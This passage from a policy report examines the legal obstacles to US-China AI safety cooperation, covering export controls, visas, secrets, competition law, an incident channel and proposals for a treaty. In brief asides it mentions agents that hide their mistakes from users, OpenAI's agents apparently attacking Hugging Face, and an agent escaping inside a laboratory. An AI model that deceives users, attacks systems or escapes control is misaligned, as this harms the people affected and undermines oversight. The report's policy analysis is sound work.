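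This creates a problem for safety research, because the simplest way to make a dangerous test safer to share is to keep part of it secret. A team that agrees to withhold its hacking targets no longer intends to publish them, so the targets lose the exclusion. They don't automatically need a licence, since most unpublished safety research belongs to a residual category that Americans can send to China without one unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Hacking is an exception because a specific control covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which usually requires a licence to send to China.

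The same control exempts information exchanged to repair a software flaw or respond to a cyber incident. A treaty could ask members to create a similar exemption for AI incident reports and for tests that approved institutes exchange. The Commerce Department could probably do this by regulation. The exemption would need a list of approved recipients, since anyone can claim to have a defensive purpose.

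The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive almost anything subject to its export controls. The list includes Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In 2025 the department added the AI company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Americans may still discuss published research with people at these organisations, but many university lawyers prefer to forbid all contact because that is easier than explaining what is allowed.

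Rules on hardware and models are less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. After meeting Xi in November 2026, US officials said they would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A treaty cluster in China would therefore need American licences for its most advanced chips, while one in Singapore or Switzerland would raise fewer objections.

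China's commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely, including some kinds of AI. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also barred people from giving details of an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a Chinese institute found that an AI agent had used such a flaw, it might not be allowed to tell its American counterpart how the attack worked, even if American law permitted the exchange.

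### Sanctions, visas and government science

Sanctions matter more for a treaty that includes Iran, Russia or North Korea than for a project between the United States and China. American law exempts "informational materials", such as finished papers, from most emergency sanctions. The Treasury has traditionally read that exemption narrowly, so helping a sanctioned partner produce a new work may still require permission. In 2022 the Treasury issued general licences for the official business of the United Nations and some other international organisations under many sanctions programmes. A treaty secretariat could ask for the same treatment, so that scientists at its workshops would not need separate licences.

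An AI treaty could also sort joint projects by sensitivity, as UN sanctions on North Korea do. In 2016 the Security Council suspended most official scientific cooperation with the country. A UN committee must approve each exception in the most sensitive fields, such as nuclear science. In other fields, the cooperating state decides for itself whether the work could help North Korea's weapons programmes, and notifies the committee beforehand.

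Visa refusals can stop joint projects even when no export licence is needed. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese postgraduates and researchers from getting American student and exchange visas if they have ties to an institution that the US government believes supports China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian science for military purposes. The State Department has published no list of these institutions, so applicants have to guess whether theirs is included. On the Chinese side, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

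Scientists can get around some of these barriers by meeting in a third country, as they did for the Singapore Consensus. An AI treaty could go further by adopting a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives members 30 days to provide the inspectors they have accepted with visas valid for at least two years. The treaty could apply the same rule to named evaluators, while letting a host country object to individuals.

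Government scientists face further limits. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, but they confined it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Agencies therefore can't use the agreement as a framework for joint work on AI safety, though it doesn't forbid such work.

Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless they certify that the project will not leak sensitive technology. This restriction, known as the Wolf Amendment, does not name the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It also covers only bilateral work, which is a practical reason to put American and Chinese scientists in a project with other countries.

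Some scientists avoid even work that the law permits. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese ties, and several of those cases collapsed. *Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. A licence would not reassure someone who fears an investigation, so a treaty might need to promise that scientists who follow its procedures will not be prosecuted for the contact itself.

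### Trade secrets and state secrets

Companies hold most of the information a treaty body would want. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that sends its test logs to dozens of governments without a confidentiality agreement could lose its rights in them. American officials can face criminal penalties for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation. A testing centre that learned how to break a private model's safeguards would therefore need the developer's consent or legal authority before telling foreign partners.

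The remedy is a domestic law that authorises disclosure to the treaty body, combined with rules on how that body protects the information. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex limits access to staff who need the information, requires them to sign secrecy agreements and provides for an investigation if something leaks. Chemical companies accepted inspections on those terms, although the methods behind a frontier model are probably more valuable to a competitor than an inspector's notes on a factory.

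State secrets are harder to share. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory, so a test of whether a chatbot could help build a nuclear bomb can easily contain classified information. In 2025, Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency found a partial way around this. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. Governments could exchange such filters without exchanging the secrets behind them, although a rival could still probe a filter to learn what it catches.

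### Competition law

Rival companies that discuss safety may also discuss release dates, prices or planned research spending. Agreements on any of these can break competition law in the United States, the European Union and China. If three developers agreed to delay their next models until they had a better safety test, a regulator might view the agreement as a sensible precaution or as competitors colluding to hold back a product.

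A European case shows how competition law can permit some technical cooperation and prohibit other kinds. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. During years of meetings about systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank. By analogy, AI companies could probably agree on a common form for reporting incidents, but an agreement not to exceed a minimum level of safety would carry serious legal risk.

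American law protects companies that cooperate from some of the risk of competition claims. Companies in a joint research venture can notify the government, which limits any damages they might owe. They can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they act on it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted exchanges about cyber threats from federal competition law, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. The law doesn't prevent all exchanges about AI safety, since six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

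A treaty could require members to protect companies from competition law when they share information on a defined list of subjects, such as incidents, test methods and flaws in safeguards. The list should exclude prices and customers. Governments would do better to order any joint pause in development than to let companies arrange it privately, because competition law is more likely to prohibit a private agreement than conduct that a statute requires.

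### One joint project, step by step

Suppose a university in California and one in Shanghai want to test whether AI agents hide their mistakes from users. They start with English and Mandarin tasks on an open-weight model. Later they want to add hacking tasks and a closed American model.

| Step | Main obstacle | What the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the partner | the US Entity List | no licence if the Chinese university is not listed; otherwise a Commerce Department licence to send it controlled material |
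| Pay for the work | the US-China science agreement leaves out AI | separate national grants, or a treaty fund open to both |
| Bring a Chinese doctoral student to California | the 2020 visa proclamation | a visa, or a waiver if the student has restricted ties |
| Exchange ordinary tasks and code | deemed exports and export controls | no licence if the team intends to publish everything |
| Send records of Chinese users to California | China's data laws | approval from Chinese authorities for sensitive records, or invented records instead |
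| Add secret hacking tasks | US controls on intrusion software; China's rule on software flaws | a US licence and a Chinese exemption |
| Test a closed model from Shanghai | the developer's terms and trade secrets | the developer's consent, or a treaty right of access |

The universities could legally start the first part now, without an export licence, if they used an unlisted partner and invented user records and planned to publish. They would still have to disclose the partnership to any American agency that funded them, and a cautious university might take months to approve it.

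The project gets much harder when the team adds hacking tests. American agencies should decide on a licence application within 90 days unless they refer it to the president, but they can refuse it, and the Chinese partner would need its own permission. The developer could also refuse, since Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The team could avoid that obstacle by running the closed model in California and sending only scores to Shanghai, but the Chinese scientists would then have to trust results they couldn't reproduce.

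The most useful treaty clause would oblige each member to issue a general licence for a defined class of projects. The licence would name the approved institutes, the kinds of material they may exchange and the staff who may see it. A member could refuse a project only by giving a reason within, say, 30 days. The clause would have to bind both the United States and China, because a US licence would not affect the Chinese rule on software flaws.

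### The US-China incident channel

Even if the law allowed every exchange, a government could share only what it knew. The law firm Marks & Clerk's summary of the UN scientific panel's findings describes a gap between what companies know about safety and what society knows. Without independent testing, the public largely depends on the developers' goodwill.

This gap could undermine the most concrete agreement so far between the two leading AI powers. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Their governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a Reuters report quoted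 in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

The United States and China use different names for the dialogue they agreed to hold. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune. The difference matters if officials disagree about scope, because a dialogue on AI can cover ordinary chatbots and fraud, while one on superintelligence might not.

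In a speech in New York in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He added that their interests would not always align (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

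Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In Xinhua's broader, less specific account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff). The leaders therefore discussed AI by the deadline, but as of early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue, a list of participants or any testing practices they had exchanged. Officials may have met privately, but there is no public evidence yet that the promised exchange on testing took place.

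Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the channel has a more basic problem, because AI companies in the two countries do not provide the information it would need. No American federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that might help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadline for reporting and does not require them to tell a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents but cannot enforce them.

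China has more authority over its companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. Lee and Hedlin are concerned about expertise in China's case. Several ministries share oversight, China has no central institute for testing advanced AI, and many of the most skilled evaluators work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

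The argument is persuasive about frontier AI, although governments do have some information. California's reporting law covers the largest American developers, and the state may pass their reports to federal officials. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report significant cyber incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. The American and Chinese governments would therefore probably hear about an AI agent that shut down a hospital, but they are less likely to hear about one that escaped inside a laboratory and caused no damage.

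A reporting duty also can't make a company disclose what it has not discovered. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Washington could not have sent a warning during that week, even over a perfect hotline, because neither the government nor OpenAI knew the source.

Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing compulsory, with outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency. They want Beijing to divide the work among its ministries and give evaluators more computing power. They suggest a framework from Z.ai and the safety group Concordia AI as a possible model for deciding when to release weights. It classes models as green if they are safe to publish in full, yellow if their release should be staged or restricted, and red if they must wait for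 review. An American institute could use the published framework freely, but working more closely with Z.ai would be complicated because the company is on the Entity List.

A treaty could require every member to pass its own reporting law, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to adopt domestic legislation. It should also set a deadline for members to respond to each other. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had an emergency line.

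### What researchers and governments have managed so far

Scientists have a better record of cooperation than their governments, but a weaker one than is often assumed. Bucknall and colleagues report that China is the top foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, but this ranking gives little indication of how many papers the two countries' researchers write together.

Those data end in 2022, and newer figures exist only for AI research in general. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rise of the period. WIRED later examined papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It found that 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) had authors from institutions in both countries in 2024, and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) did in 2025. Collaboration therefore continued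 through several years of export controls, but grew more slowly than the field.

These counts have limits. WIRED used an AI model to help read the papers, and one conference may not be typical. Both sets of figures count institutions, not nationalities, so they exclude collaboration between a Chinese scientist and an American colleague at Stanford. Neither set shows whether safety papers followed the same trend after 2022.

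AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts reviews the state of AI every five years, gives a harsher assessment of talks between governments. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of 12 (Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*). One of the report's main findings is that AI governance is fragmented and increasingly a matter of national security, with "little international consensus among states on its direction" (Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

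Press accounts make the verdict sound more severe. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying Japan's Yomiuri, reports that AI100 found the international talks had brought no progress. In this account, the panel also criticises summit declarations for having no legal force, says attention has moved from safety to economic benefits, and faults the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win.

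The criticism of the declarations is fair, since none of the six described earlier is binding. But "no progress" is too sweeping if it includes technical work, because government institutes had run three joint tests and agreed on common guidance by July 2026. The report covers five years, but the talks had lasted only three years, since the summits began in late 2023. The panel also finished writing before it could judge the November meetings, and it warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

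### Security first, a pact without trust, or the UN

Some officials see technical exchange as a security loss because they believe AI will decide military and economic power. If so, a small lead is very valuable, and sharing even safety research can reduce it. They also argue that a Chinese laboratory cannot credibly promise to keep a secret from its government, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins" (ABC News).

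To Chinese officials, an offer to cooperate on safety can look like a way to preserve an American lead. They accuse Washington of trying to suppress Chinese companies and create an AI monopoly. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development. He said this would need cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

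The security argument is strongest for hacking tools and closed models. It is much weaker for incident forms or tests of false answers, and a government gains almost no security by refusing to cooperate on those too. A narrower objection is that officials often can't tell beforehand which kind of work a project will become. This uncertainty is a reason to review projects as they change, as the Shanghai example would require, but not to ban cooperation generally.

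Chatham House, a British policy institute, is pessimistic for different reasons. It argues that rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the power of private companies have made cooperation on AI nearly impossible, and that lasting governance may appear only after a crisis. The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents fits that pattern, since states adopted it five months after Chernobyl. Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan if the first one could be very large, but negotiators could draft a text in advance.

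Other analysts think rivals can make a useful pact without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves. If the signs showed that dangerous capabilities were arriving faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that both sides prefer to comply.

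Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. Without a treaty, the task force's members inspect one another's systems, and it publishes lists of countries with serious failings, whose banks then find it harder to do business abroad. Its toughest list has included countries such as Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, but never the United States or China. An AI pact would have to deter these two countries in particular, and no outside body has comparable power over them.

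Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the two leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The September agreement met that standard, but it barely begins to meet Wagman's higher one because it contains no agreed warning signs and no penalty.

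A third group of governments wants the UN to lead. Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention, and China supports a central role for the UN while building its own organisation in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) presents the meetings of mid-2026 as evidence that the United States and China are moving further apart. For many smaller states, the main argument for the UN is fairness. All 193 members would have a voice, whereas a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave the other 191 to live with risks and rules they had not discussed.

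The usual objection to working through the UN is that it moves slowly and cannot make a great power comply. The United States has rejected global governance of AI outright, and either it or China could veto Security Council enforcement. A large forum is also a bad place to discuss hazardous test material.

Governments have combined drafting by a few states with membership open to all before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed the text of a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks of talks, after years of failed negotiation. They then opened the treaty to all states, and more than 100 others joined. AI negotiators could let the governments of the main developers draft the rules on dangerous tests, and have the UN oversee incident reporting and help with evaluation. Poorer states might still object to signing rules that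 others had written, as many have objected to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, so the treaty would need to let them propose amendments from the start.
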